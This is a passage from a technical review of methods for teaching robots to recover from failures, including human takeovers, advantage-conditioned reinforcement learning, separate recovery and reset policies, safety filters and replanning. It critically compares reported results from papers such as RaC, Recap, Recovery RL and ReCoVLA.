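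The episode ends early because data collected after the operator steps in may be of little use. If the operator inserts the hanger neatly, the next sub-task starts from a state that the policy might not have reached alone. In a simulated assembly task, ending the episode after each intervention led to better policies than letting the robot continue.

RaC builds on *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), a method developed for driving in which the policy also runs until a person takes over. An expert takes the wheel when the car gets into danger, steers it back to safety and returns control to the policy. The computer saves only the expert's actions. Ordinary DAgger can collect labels from people while the policy is driving, which is harder for them because the car doesn't respond to what they do.

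Hu and colleagues describe HG-DAgger as a method that collects corrections, but Kelly and colleagues call the saved stretches "recovery trajectories", and their method allows an operator to go back. The difference from RaC lies in what operators do without instructions. In the simulated assembly task, operators who were free to choose recorded three to ten frames of correction for every frame of recovery, compared with one to two under RaC's rule.

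The main tests used two seven-jointed arms and three real tasks: hanging a shirt, sealing an airtight container and packing a burger into a takeaway box. Each evaluation had 60 trials. In shirt hanging, RaC succeeded in 78.3% of trials after training on five hours of data. An earlier system, ALOHA Unleashed, reached 75.0% with more than 5,000 demonstrations. That is about 89 hours of data if each demonstration took a minute, as Hu and colleagues assume.

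These figures support a claim about how much data the systems need, but not about which succeeds more often. With 60 trials, the 95% confidence interval for RaC's success rate runs from about 66% to 87%, so the two systems may be equally good. Hu and colleagues used the same kind of shirts, hanger and rack as the earlier work, but a different robot and policy. The 89-hour estimate leaves out 3,313 demonstrations of a messier version of the task, which the earlier policy also trained on, but RaC's data budget leaves out runs that an operator watched without having to intervene.

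In the more reliable comparison, on a single robot, RaC needed at most half as much data as training on ordinary demonstrations to hang shirts equally well, and it consistently outperformed HG-DAgger. A factor of two is a safer estimate of RaC's benefit than the factor of ten or more from comparing different laboratories.

Hu and colleagues also report "test-time scaling", meaning that success rises with the number of recoveries a policy performs. For the policy from each successive training round, they plotted the average number of recoveries in successful runs against the success rate, and the points lie close to a straight line. But the later policies had also trained on more data of every kind, which could have raised both numbers. Counting only successful runs also leaves out recoveries in runs that still failed.

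A controlled test would vary how many recoveries a single policy may make, as Landeg and Tambe did with retreats. Recoveries also take time, which matters if the robot works to a deadline. In simulation, RaC's successful runs lasted longer than those of policies trained on plain demonstrations or with HG-DAgger.

### Learning while the robot works

RaC discards what the robot did before a takeover. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) introduced Sirius, which keeps this part and uses the moment of the takeover as a sign of quality. The robot does its normal work under supervision, and an operator steps in when needed to make sure the task succeeds. Meanwhile, Sirius trains the next policy on what the robot and the operator have done so far.

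The software sorts every recorded action into one of four classes c: demonstration, robot action, intervention, or robot action just before an intervention. It then trains the policy π to maximise the average of

w(c) × log π(a | s)

where a is the action, s the state and w(c) the weight of the class. Interventions get a high weight because they show what to do in difficult states. The actions just before them get a low weight because the operator evidently thought that they were leading to failure. If the gripper drifts away from a bowl for a second before the operator takes over, plain cloning would teach the policy to drift, while Sirius largely ignores that second.

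Sirius raised success rates over the best earlier methods by 8% in two simulated tasks and by 27% in two real ones. A robot that works for months accumulates a lot of data, much of it repetitive. Keeping 15% of the data was enough to maintain performance, and training converged faster.

The weights depend on when the operator takes over. If the operator reacts late, the original mistake may fall outside the low-weight stretch, and the policy will learn to copy it. If the operator takes over too readily, the software gives low weight to actions that were fine.

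Interventions should become rarer as the policy improves. *ARMADA* (2025) describes a later system that detects failures automatically and rewinds the robot before a person helps. After two rounds of further training, its intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. However, because of the rewinding, ARMADA needed more interventions than Sirius at the start, so it had more room to improve.

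Researchers can also use the moments when people intervene to set an alarm threshold. Kelly and colleagues trained an ensemble of driving policies and recorded how much its members disagreed each time the expert took over. They used the average of the last quarter of these values as the threshold. Simulated cars that started in states where disagreement was above the threshold had 12 times as many collisions per metre as cars that started below it. The threshold needed no separate calibration, but it has no conformal guarantee.

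### Recap

People can only correct mistakes they notice in time, and they can rarely improve details such as speed. Physical Intelligence, the company that developed π0.5, therefore combines human corrections with reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns from the results of its own attempts. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) call this method Recap and use it to train a VLA, also named π\*0.6.

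Simply copying the robot's own runs would teach it to repeat its mistakes. Recap first estimates which actions helped, using a value function, a second network that predicts from the camera images how the run will go. A run loses 1 point for every step, plus a large penalty if it fails. The value V of a promising situation is therefore minus the number of steps left until success. In a situation that usually ends in failure, V is much lower.

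The advantage of an action is the change in outlook that followed it:

A = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N + V_after − V_before

Here r₁ to r_N are the rewards for the next N steps, each −1 unless the run ends. In the training on each task, N is 50, or one second of movement. Suppose a robot folding a shirt has 500 steps to go, so V is −500. If it has 450 to go a second later, the advantage is −50 − 450 + 500 = 0, exactly as expected. If it has found a quicker fold and has 400 to go, the advantage is +50. If it has crumpled the shirt and now needs 600, the advantage is −150. (The software rescales the values to lie between −1 and 0.)

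This helps to find the action that caused a failure. Physical Intelligence's announcement of *π\*0.6* (2025) gives the example of a robot that picks up an espresso machine's portafilter at the wrong angle and so can't insert it later. If the value function has learned that such grasps lead to failure, V drops at the grasp, before the insertion fails.

Recap then adds a line of text to the policy's input, either "Advantage: positive" if A is above a threshold or "Advantage: negative" otherwise. For most tasks, the engineer sets the threshold so that about 40% of the data from the robot's new runs counts as positive. The policy trains on all the data and learns what both good and bad actions look like. When the robot is at work, the input always contains "Advantage: positive". The value function isn't needed then, so it doesn't slow the robot down.

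Recap can thus teach a policy to recover using runs that contain mistakes. In one episode, the left arm swung up and crumpled a shirt that the robot had already folded, and the robot then folded it again. The value function scored the swing as bad and the refolding as good, so the policy could learn from the refolding without copying the swing. But the robot must already recover sometimes, because Recap relies on chance variation and human corrections to produce new behaviour.

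The software marks every human correction as positive, whatever the value function predicts, so a clumsy correction enters the training data as a good example. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that operators don't always act well and that taking over disturbs the run.

The table shows results for four jobs on a two-armed robot. The run counts and time limits come from the 2025 version of *π\*0.6*. The changes are relative to the same model after training on demonstrations of the task, except for boxes, where they are relative to the previous round.

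| Task | Time limit | New runs, unaided / with corrections | Successes per hour | Success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | 600 / 0 | up 50% | success above 90%, already high before |
| Folding varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 s | 450 / 287 | more than doubled | failures about halved, success below 90% |
| Making a double espresso | 200 s | 414 / 429 | more than doubled | failures about halved, success above 90% |
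| Assembling boxes | 600 s | 1,200 / 720 | fell in round one, doubled in round two | about 90% each for folding and labelling |

The company's announcement claims that the success rate for espresso also more than doubled, which is hard to reconcile with the paper. If failures halved and the final success rate is a little above 90%, it must have started at around 80%.

Physical Intelligence also ran longer demonstrations, in which the robot made espresso for 13 hours, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours, and assembled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory. These runs suggest that the robot can deal with many small mishaps in a row, but the company chose which runs to show. In the measured tests, most box assembly failures happened because the robot ran out of time.

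Recap can also remove a specific mistake. Amin and colleagues laid out a T-shirt in a way that often led the earlier policy to fold it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 runs each, the robot folded it correctly 97% of the time. They attribute this entirely to the robot's own practice, but an appendix to the 2025 version of their paper lists 658 episodes with human corrections for the same experiment, so it isn't clear that practice alone was enough.

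It is also unclear how much the corrections contribute in general. Removing the unaided runs from the training data made the policy worse on T-shirts and shorts, but that task had few or no corrections, so the comparison mostly shows that practice helps beyond demonstrations alone. Amin and colleagues say that the value of each kind of data depends on the task and that using both usually works best.

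Recap still takes a lot of human work. People judge every run against a list of quality criteria, put the shirts and boxes back for the next attempt, and provide the corrections. The 1,920 box runs would take 320 hours of robot time if each lasted the full ten minutes. Each training round also uses about 200 hours on an H100, a high-end graphics processor, ranging from 20 to 520 hours.

### Practising one difficult movement

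Often only a few seconds of a task are hard. A robot may pick up a screwdriver without trouble but fail to fit its tip into a tiny screw. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) describes a method for such cases that trains the policy during the practice session, whereas Recap collects a large batch of runs and retrains afterwards.

The large VLA stays fixed. An added network compresses the VLA's internal representation of the scene into a short summary, called an RL token, which two small networks, a critic and an actor, take as input. The critic estimates how well a proposed action chunk will turn out. The actor adjusts the VLA's chunk to raise that estimate. A penalty keeps the adjusted chunk close to the original unless a different one scores clearly higher. Because both networks are small, a computer on the robot can update them hundreds of times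 a second. If the robot gets stuck, a person can step in, and the correction becomes part of the training data.

Physical Intelligence tested the method on driving a screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in a network cable and a power cord. It made the hardest stages up to three times as fast. For the network cable, the median attempt took 228 time steps with the original VLA, 146 when a person steered the robot, and 66 after training. Half of the trained policy's attempts were faster than every human demonstration, which would be hard to achieve by only copying people.

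Training on the cable task took two hours, but only 15 minutes of that produced robot data. Resets and other overheads took up the rest, so a fixture that pulls the plug out automatically might save more time than a better learning algorithm. The published results give speed and successes per unit of time, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from better first attempts and how much from better recoveries after a miss.

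### Generated failures

All of these methods depend on a real robot failing, but a computer can also create failures. *RACER* (Dai, Lee and colleagues, 2024) automatically adds failures and recoveries to expert demonstrations, with a detailed text description of each. A vision-language model trained on this data supervises the robot during a task. It generates text describing what went wrong and how to move next, and the policy turns this text into motion. RACER outperformed an earlier policy, Robotic View Transformer, on long simulated tasks, tasks whose goal changed midway, unseen tasks and a real robot.

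*FailSafe* (2025) trains a vision-language model on generated failures to recognise failures and propose corrective movements. In simulation, the model was right about whether a failure had occurred in 91% of cases and about the type of failure in 84%. Its proposed movements had a cosine similarity of 0.65 with the reference recovery (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), while general-purpose vision-language models scored close to zero. A proposal can differ from the reference and still work, so the similarity is only a rough guide to how often the robot would succeed.

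The main objection to generated failures is that they may differ from the ones the policy actually makes. Hu and colleagues argue against asking operators to stage mistakes because each policy has its own errors, which may not match the failures a person expects. Simulated failures can also be unrepresentative. If a simulator produces mostly grasps that miss to the left or right, but the real policy tends to close the gripper too early, the training will cover the wrong states. An engineer can check this by recording a few dozen real failures and counting how many resemble the generated ones.

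### Hours, breakages and new tasks

Among the methods that teach a whole task on a real robot, RaC needs the fewest recorded hours. Its policy learned to hang shirts from five hours of task data, whereas Recap starts from a VLA pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. But RaC needs an operator throughout. Sirius also needs one, although its robot finishes useful work in the meantime. Recap's unaided runs don't need anyone at the controls, so one person could in principle oversee several robots, only judging the results and resetting the scenes. Generating failures takes engineering time at first, but each further example takes very little.

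The methods also differ in how much damage they cause. With RaC and Sirius, an operator who reacts quickly can prevent most damage by taking over early. Kelly and colleagues warn against using HG-DAgger where a person can't recognise and respond to danger in time. Recap's value function needs examples of failure to learn to recognise it, and in one failed episode the robot knocked over a water filter while getting it out of a fridge. An engineer training a robot to handle porcelain bowls might use plastic ones until the policy has improved. The RL-token method carries less risk because the robot stays close to the VLA's own movements and practises only one part of the task, and failures in a simulator damage nothing.

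There is little evidence that recovery skills carry over to new tasks. Hu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each task. Amin and colleagues also fine-tuned a separate version of π\*0.6 for each task, and they measured it in the setting where they had collected the data. In their demonstration, the robot folded new laundry in a new home, which is encouraging, but the task was the same. A robot that has learned to free a caught hanger may therefore need new interventions before it can deal with a slipping bowl. RACER's results on unseen tasks are the most direct evidence of transfer, perhaps because advice such as "move back and lower the gripper" applies to many objects.

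Hu and colleagues suggest combining the methods by starting reinforcement learning from a policy trained with RaC. They reason that a policy that already backs up and retries would explore more usefully than one that cannot recover from its first mistake, but they have not yet tested this.

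## Separate recovery policies and reset skills

RaC and Recap train a single policy both to do a task and to recover when something goes wrong. Another design uses two policies, one that does the task and one that resets the robot or the objects, plus a rule for choosing which policy controls the arm.

### One policy or two

The two goals can conflict, especially in reinforcement learning, where the robot learns by trial and error. An engineer who trains a single policy usually subtracts a penalty from the reward each time the robot causes an accident. If the penalty is too small, the robot breaks bowls, and if it is too large, the robot learns to stay away from them. With two policies, the engineer doesn't have to find the right penalty.

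A separate recovery policy can also serve several tasks. For example, a robot may need to set a fallen cup upright while pouring, loading a dishwasher or clearing a table. An engineer can add the policy to a large VLA without retraining the VLA, which avoids the risk that retraining makes it forget skills it already has.

The disadvantage of a separate recovery policy is that the robot needs a reliable way to tell when to switch to it. RaC's policy can back up without explicitly detecting a failure, but a separate policy does nothing until a monitor or critic triggers it.

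### Recovery RL

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, compared the two designs directly. In one of their simulated tasks, a gripper has to pull a red block out from among others without toppling any. The method works as follows:

1. An engineer records the robot breaking the rule on purpose. For the block task, this gave 20,000 steps, 363 of which contained a violation.
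2. A critic learns from these records to estimate the risk of a future violation.
3. A recovery policy learns to choose actions that make this risk as low as possible.
4. The robot then practises the task. At each step the task policy proposes an action, the critic scores it, and the controller either executes it or hands control to the recovery policy.
5. The critic and both policies keep learning from the results.

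The critic's score for an action a in state s is

Q_risk(s, a) = Σ γᵏ × P(violation after k steps)

where γ is a number below 1 that makes distant violations count for less. The switching rule is

execute a_task if Q_risk(s, a_task) ≤ ε, and a_rec otherwise

Here a_task is the proposed action, a_rec is the recovery policy's action and ε is the risk limit. One version of the method used γ = 0.75 and ε = 0.25 for the block task. Suppose the gripper is holding the red block, a neighbouring block leans against it, and the task policy proposes lifting immediately. If lifting has a 60% chance of toppling the neighbour two steps later, the score is 0.75² × 0.6 = 0.34, which is above the limit, so the recovery policy takes over. If the task policy instead proposes nudging the red block aside first, with a 20% chance of toppling the neighbour at the same point, the score is 0.11 and the robot goes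 ahead. The trained robot learned to nudge the block away before grasping it.

γ limits how far ahead the critic can detect failures. At γ = 0.75, a block certain to topple in four steps scores 0.32, but one certain to topple in five scores 0.24, so the robot continues. A larger γ gives earlier warnings, but if it is too large, scores rise almost everywhere and no longer separate safe states from unsafe ones.

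The task policy also has to learn from steps when the recovery policy acted. The software stores the action that the task policy proposed and what happened next, so the task policy learns that proposing to lift leads to the arm backing away. When Thananjeyan and colleagues stored the executed action instead, the robot rarely completed the task.

Recovery RL tested its method on six simulated tasks and on a surgical robot that had to bring its tip within 2 millimetres of a target without touching obstacles. It scored each method by dividing the number of successes by the number of violations over the whole of training. By this measure, its method did 2 to 20 times better in simulation than the best method that trained one policy for both goals, and 3 times better on the real robot, with three runs per method. Most of the rival methods used the same pretrained critic, so the comparison tests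 the separation itself. However, the robots were still exploring during these tests. A VLA that has finished training doesn't explore, so its two goals may conflict less.

The remaining violations had different causes in different tasks. In the block task, the recovery policy was already in control for at least 95% of them, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery came too late or didn't work. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging because the robot could call a person at that point, though the person would have only a few steps to act. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy wasn't active for any of the violations because the critic hadn't detected the danger.

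### Actions that the robot can undo

Recovery RL needs examples of what counts as a violation. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, use a more general test, which is whether the robot could still get back to where it started. They train a reset policy alongside the task policy and reward it for returning the scene to its starting state. If the reward is 1 for a completed reset and 0 otherwise, the reset policy's value function Q_reset(s, a) is the probability that a reset will succeed after action a. The robot executes a proposed action only if

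Q_reset(s, a) > Q_min

If the reset policy's chance of undoing an action is below a threshold, Q_min, the controller aborts the attempt before the action happens and the reset policy takes over. For example, a robot might have a 90% chance of returning a bowl after pushing it towards the middle of the counter, but a 30% chance after pushing it over the edge. With Q_min at 40%, the robot makes the first push and aborts the second. As the reset policy improves, more actions meet the threshold and the robot can explore further.

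Eysenbach and colleagues train an ensemble of 20 value functions to guard against errors in unfamiliar states. By default, the robot aborts if any value function's estimate falls below the limit. A version with only one value function failed to learn to push a puck with an arm. If the reset policy has not succeeded after a set number of attempts, the robot asks for a manual reset.

All tests were in simulation. On the puck task, the method reached the same reward as ordinary training with half as many manual resets. With a running robot on a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many and earned a higher reward, because the robot spent less time stuck at the bottom. When the robot was allowed four reset attempts on the puck task instead of one, manual resets fell by a further factor of 2.5, but the reward dropped by up to a quarter.

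Requiring every action to be reversible is too strict for many household jobs, since a robot can't undo steps such as pouring milk. *Leave no Trace* assumes that the robot can reset from at least one state in which the task is complete. Recovery RL only returns the robot to a nearby safe state, which is usually easier. *Leave no Trace* also treats all manual resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. The robot can learn to avoid a dangerous state only after it has been in that state or a similar one.

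*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) introduces PAINT, a method meant to reduce the supervision that this learning takes. PAINT teaches the robot to avoid irreversible states by giving any action that leads to one a lower reward than the worst ordinary outcome. It also trains a classifier to estimate the probability that the current state is reversible. The robot calls a person when this estimate drops below 0.5, so it asks for help only when it seems to be in an irreversible state already.

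When the person comes to reset the scene, they also label the recent states as reversible or irreversible. The states change from reversible to irreversible at most once, so the person doesn't have to judge each one. They judge the middle state of the recording, then the middle of the half that contains the change, and so on. About 15 answers are enough to label 25,000 steps.

In a simulated task where a robot moves a mug to different places on a table, PAINT needed 80 interventions and 1,021 labels. In a peg insertion task, it needed 124 interventions and 2,083 labels. This is roughly one intervention for every 25,000 steps. *Leave no Trace*, which calls for help only after a reset has failed, needed far more interventions. However, PAINT's classifier can mark too many places as irreversible. In a maze, it marked nearly everything away from the path to the goal, including places the robot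 could have left. This helped training by keeping the robot on the path, but it would make a deployed robot call people unnecessarily.

An engineer could combine the two methods so that the robot asks for help before it does damage. When Q_reset shows that a proposed action is hard to undo, the robot could stop and ask a person whether to go ahead. Neither study tested this combination.

### Safety filters in a world model

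Recovery RL's critic estimates how likely a violation is if the robot continues as usual, whereas a latent safety filter estimates whether the robot can still avoid failure. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a filter that works on camera images. A world model compresses the images into a latent state z, a list of numbers, and predicts the next latent state f(z, a) for each action a. A classifier ℓ(z) gives negative values to failures, such as a bowl on the floor.

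These labelled failures are not enough, because a bowl that is tipping over the edge of the counter hasn't fallen yet. The filter therefore computes a larger set, which also includes every state from which all possible actions lead to failure. In its simplest form, the calculation is

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over a of V(f(z, a))}

and states with a negative V are unsafe. Suppose the tipping bowl has ℓ = 0.3, since it is still on the counter, but even the robot's best action leads to a state with V = −0.2. Then V is −0.2 for the tipping bowl too. While the robot works, the filter checks the state that each proposed action would lead to. If its V is too low, a safety-preserving policy takes over and steers towards higher values. The latent state had 544 numbers in one experiment, too many for an exact solution, so neural networks approximate V and its guarantee is only as good as they are.

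The calculation also depends on the world model's predictions, which can be wrong in unfamiliar situations. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) shows a case in which the predicted robot suddenly jumps from a dangerous place to a safe one. Such errors are especially harmful because V depends on the best action. If the model correctly predicts that nine actions end at −0.2 but wrongly predicts 0.5 for the tenth, the tipping bowl gets V = 0.3 and looks safe.

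One remedy is to treat an unfamiliar state as a failure. If the model's epistemic uncertainty about the tenth prediction exceeds a limit, the filter replaces 0.5 with a negative value such as −1. The best remaining action then has a value of −0.2, so the filter detects the danger. The reachability calculation also steers the robot away from states that lead inevitably to unfamiliar ones. As with novelty scores, the robot also avoids unfamiliar states that are harmless.

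An ordinary latent filter has a fixed set of failures, which the engineer chooses before training. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user change that set by supplying an image of something to avoid, such as a bowl at the edge of the counter. The filter then treats a latent state as a failure if its similarity to the image exceeds a calibrated threshold.

### ReCoVLA

The methods so far mostly try to prevent failures. *ReCoVLA* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds a library of small policies for recovering from particular failures, and leaves the existing VLA unchanged. Like the residual policy in UPS, each small policy adds a correction to the VLA's actions. To build the library, *ReCoVLA* runs the VLA in simulation and has a vision-language model analyse the failed runs. For each run, the model identifies the type of failure, the stage of the task, the objects involved and the kinds of progress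 that a recovery should be rewarded for. Ordinary software then compiles these choices into a reward, and reinforcement learning trains one residual policy for each type of failure.

The reward has four possible parts: getting closer to an object, grasping it, moving it towards its target and closing something such as a lid. Suppose a piece of broccoli has landed in a bowl 40 centimetres from the right dish. Moving it 10 centimetres closer earns 0.25 because it covers a quarter of the distance. The robot could earn the same reward by shoving the broccoli along the table, so ReCoVLA adds stage gates, which withhold the reward for moving an object until the robot has grasped it. The vision-language model selects parts rather than writing the reward itself, which makes the result more predictable.

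Hu, Huang and colleagues tested the method with π0.5 on a Fetch robot, which has one arm and a wheeled base. They trained the residual policies in simulation and used them on the real robot without further training. The table gives success rates in per cent, first in simulation and then on the real robot. Each figure is based on 20 trials.

| Method | Sorting vegetables | Throwing away cans | Packing a toolbox | Average |
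|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 30 / 25 | 55 / 45 | 25 / 10 | 37 / 27 |
| One residual policy with a general task reward | 20 / 10 | 70 / 55 | 30 / 15 | 40 / 27 |
| Failure-specific rewards, no gates | 45 / 45 | 60 / 45 | 40 / 30 | 48 / 40 |
| ReCoVLA, with gates | 65 / 60 | 75 / 75 | 60 / 50 | 67 / 62 |

The last two rows give the most informative comparison, because the methods differ only in the gates. The gates added 18 percentage points in simulation and 22 on the real robot. Comparing ReCoVLA with π0.5 alone also includes the effect of the residual policies' extra training, 300,000 simulated steps each. The single residual policy with a general reward had such training too, but it didn't improve the average on the real robot.

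ReCoVLA also outperformed π0.5 alone with slightly different objects, such as tomatoes in place of pumpkins, succeeding in 53% of trials against 10%. In simulation on the three original tasks, it succeeded in 67% of trials, compared with 43% for RACER, which uses one policy both to do the task and to recover. The two systems differ in many other ways, so the separate policies may not be the reason for the gap.

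On the real robot, the vision-language model examines five images taken 15 seconds apart. It named the right type of failure in 99 of 117 cases (85%) when choosing only among the failures known for the current task. Something had gone wrong in all of these cases, so the result doesn't show how often the model would start a recovery when nothing was wrong.

### Recova

ReCoVLA can't learn a new recovery while the robot is at work. *Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can add to its skills after deployment. It begins with a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs. The agent builds a digital twin, a simulation matched to recordings of the real workstation, and tries the task there. When an attempt fails, the agent diagnoses the failure and develops a correction, such as "push the stuck ring down". Successful attempts train one policy, and successful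 corrections train a second, which takes a recovery instruction as input.

On the real robot, a vision-language model monitors the task policy and checks about every ten seconds whether it needs help. What happens next depends on the scene:

- If the robot has stalled but the scene is intact, a person finishes the task by remote control.
- If the scene is disturbed and the recovery policy has learned a suitable skill, it gets up to 50 seconds to restore the scene.
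- If no learned skill applies, or the attempt fails, a person demonstrates the recovery.

After an autonomous recovery, the model compares the scene with images from the start of the attempt. The task policy must be able to start again, but the objects don't have to be in exactly the same places. Liu, Cheng and colleagues add the human demonstrations and successful runs to the training data for the appropriate policy, then retrain both policies. A person therefore has to help with a new kind of failure at first, but the robot may be able to handle it alone in a later round.

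The tests used two-armed robots on four tasks. DAgger here means several rounds of retraining the task policy on its successes and on human demonstrations. Each figure is the percentage of 20 trials that succeeded.

| Method | Pencil box | Stacking rings | Drawing a mahjong tile | Discarding a tile | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First task policy | 20 | 35 | 25 | 15 | 23.8 |
| After DAgger | 70 | 75 | 85 | 80 | 77.5 |
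| After DAgger, with recovery skills | 85 | 90 | 90 | 85 | 87.5 |

Most of the improvement came from retraining the task policy. Adding the recovery skills then raised successes from 62 to 70 out of 80. This difference could be due to chance, though successes rose on every task. The gains were largest for pencil boxes and rings, where one misplaced object blocks all the remaining steps.

People also intervened less often. When the robot drew mahjong tiles, a person took over in 7 of 8 episodes in the first round of data collection and in none of 7 in the fourth. These samples are very small, and even if the true rate in the fourth round were 30%, there would be an 8% chance of seeing no interventions in seven episodes. In a later session with four robots and one supervisor, the task policy completed 22 of 31 episodes, and people were in control for 11% of the robots' combined time.

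In simulation, Recova averaged 78.8% on LIBERO-Pro, a version of LIBERO with rearranged objects and changed instructions, and 64.9% on MolmoSpaces, a benchmark with more varied scenes. The best earlier methods had reached 71.7% and 38.0%. But in these tests a recovery program could take over after the task policy ran out of time and finish the task itself, so the results measure the policy combined with a program that had extra time. Liu, Cheng and colleagues also took the earlier methods' figures from other publications instead of rerunning those methods.

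### When recovery fails

A recovery library covers only the failures that someone has foreseen or met before. If ReCoVLA's model doesn't recognise a failure, the VLA carries on, which is reasonable if it has stalled but could be harmful if it is dragging a bowl towards the edge. Recova calls a person instead, which is safer but still depends on the monitor noticing the problem. A check every ten seconds, plus a typical delay of 4.5 seconds for the model's reply, is too slow to save a falling bowl, so such a system also needs a faster monitor.

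Two policies can also undo each other's work. Suppose the risk limit is 0.25 and the task policy proposes a lift with a risk score of 0.34. The recovery policy backs the arm away, then the task policy approaches again and proposes the same lift. In Recovery RL, the task policy is still training, so it can learn that proposing this lift doesn't advance the task, but a VLA with fixed weights may repeat the cycle until time runs out.

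A lower limit for returning control, say 0.10, would keep the robot from switching at every step, but it wouldn't end a longer cycle like this one. The controller has to count attempts to do that. After two interventions in a row, Recova makes the next attempt a full human demonstration, and *Leave no Trace* calls for a manual reset after a fixed number of failed reset attempts. A robot could also change its approach or its plan before it runs out of attempts.

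A recovery can also make the scene worse, particularly if the monitor has misjudged the failure. ReCoVLA's model was wrong in 15% of the cases above, and a policy trained to pick up a dropped cable could then reach for a box. The residual policies make only small corrections to the VLA's movements, which limits both the damage they can do and what they can repair. Recova's check of the restored scene prevents the task policy from restarting while the scene is still disordered, but it can't fix a broken object, and a camera may not show a crack in a bowl.

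Recovery RL's rule scores the proposed action but not the recovery action that replaces it, so switching can increase the risk. This happens if the lift scores 0.34 and the recovery action scores 0.40. An engineer can fix this by also scoring the recovery action and the option of holding still. If holding still scores 0.05, the robot should hold still and call a person.

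## Replanning after a failed step

Retrying or resetting makes sense only if the plan is still right. Suppose a user asks the kitchen robot to heat some soup, and the robot plans to open the microwave, pick up the plastic bowl, put it inside and close the door. When the arm brings the bowl to the microwave, a plate of leftovers is already inside. Another attempt would only push the bowl against the plate, so the robot needs different steps.

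A planner can tell whether to retry a failed step by checking its preconditions, the facts that must be true before the step can work. To put the bowl in the microwave, the robot needs the bowl in its gripper, an open door and enough space inside. If all three are true and the arm missed, a retry makes sense. If one is false, the robot has to make it true first. Someone may have taken the bowl, or the microwave may have been full from the start. If the robot opened the door only halfway, it has to go back to the door, even though the failure appeared at a later step.

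### The loop in the kitchen

With the full microwave, replanning works as follows:

1. **Report what happened.** Software turns the sensor readings into text: the arm stopped at the opening, the bowl is still in the gripper, the door is open and a plate is inside.
2. **Explain the failure.** The planner concludes that the plate left no room for the bowl.
3. **Change the plan.** The planner adds four steps: put the bowl on the counter, take out the plate, set it on the counter and pick up the bowl again.
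4. **Check that the new steps are possible.** The policy must have each skill, and the earlier steps must make the preconditions of the later ones true.

The check matters here because a planner could easily propose taking out the plate immediately, which a one-armed robot can't do while it holds the bowl. The robot reports again after each new step, since the counter may also be full.

### From text feedback to constant checks

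Early language-model planners such as SayCan assumed that every step had worked. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) added feedback to the planner's prompt after each step on whether the step had succeeded and which objects were present. In an office kitchen, SayCan succeeded in 30.8% of trials. Success reports raised this to 48.7%, and adding object reports raised it to 60.4%. The gain was largest when people deliberately made steps fail. In those trials, SayCan completed none of the drawer tasks, while the full system completed 44%.

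A person supplied the object reports in the kitchen, so these results depend on very good perception. In a smaller test with a real arm on a tabletop, software produced both the object lists and the success reports. Success was 20% when the planner had only the initial object list, 45% with updated lists, 40% with success reports and 90% with both. The planner needed updated lists to account for objects that were hidden at first, and success reports to repeat failed grasps. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) criticises the design because engineers had to pick the feedback by hand and the system had no general way to judge whether a step had succeeded.

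Sometimes a step fails because of something that happened several steps earlier. *REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) uses software to summarise a whole failed run from camera images, sound and the robot's own sensors. GPT-4 first checks the scene at the end of each sub-goal. If a sub-goal wasn't met, the model reads the detailed history up to that point and explains the failure. In one run, the robot's gripper was empty when it tried to put a pot on a burner at 00:44, and the history showed that the robot had dropped the pot at 00:36. If every sub-goal was met but the task still failed, the model looks for a mistake in the plan, such as turning on the second burner when the pot is on the fourth.

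Liu, Bahety and Song tested corrections on 100 simulated failures. With an explanation of the failure, the new plan completed the task after 79.1% of execution failures and 80.7% of planning failures. Without one, the rates were 41.9% and 56.1%. The system got exact information from the simulator about which objects were present and what state they were in, so a robot that relies on its own camera will probably do worse. On 30 real failures, which a person had staged by remote control, leaving out sound reduced the accuracy of explanations for execution failures by about 20%.

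REFLECT examines a run only after it has ended, whereas *DoReMi* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) checks for problems during each step. Its planner writes constraints for each step, such as "robot holds box" while the robot walks to a table. A vision-language model checks them every 0.2 seconds by answering a yes-or-no question. If the answer is no, the robot abandons the step and the planner makes a new plan.

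In simulation, a humanoid robot carried a box that it had a 4% chance of dropping each second. It succeeded in 94% of trials with DoReMi and 46% with Inner Monologue. Inner Monologue reached 96% when it received perfect feedback, but took 61.2 seconds on average because it detected a dropped box only at the end of a walk. A version of DoReMi with a fine-tuned detector also reached 96% and took 37.3 seconds.

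In another experiment by Guo and colleagues, replanning helped very little without accurate feedback about what had gone wrong. A simulated arm stacked blocks, dropping some and placing others up to 3 centimetres off. Repeating each failed step until it worked gave a success rate of 33%. Inner Monologue, which could also change the plan, reached 34% with feedback from the same vision-language model and 64% with perfect feedback. DoReMi, which used more specific questions to get its feedback, reached 55%.

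The detector can also be improved with little labelled data. In a simulated food-gathering task with several objects, fine-tuning it on 128 labelled images raised its accuracy from about 75% to 95% and the robot's success rate from 37% to 91%. The detector still needs a very low error rate because it checks five times a second, and false alarms add up over a step.

### Reasoning models that direct a VLA

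Newer systems let a vision-language model see the scene directly and give commands to a VLA. Hi Robot's planner chooses a new command every second, so it can respond to a full microwave without waiting for a failure alarm. Shi and colleagues trained this small model on robot data, and its commands were over 40% more accurate than those of GPT-4o, a much larger model without that training. GPT-4o sometimes told the robot to pick up an object while its gripper was full. When a human expert gave the commands, the VLA carried them out almost flawlessly, so most failures came from planning. But Shi and colleagues trained the two models separately, and the planner gets no direct information about how well the VLA performs each command.

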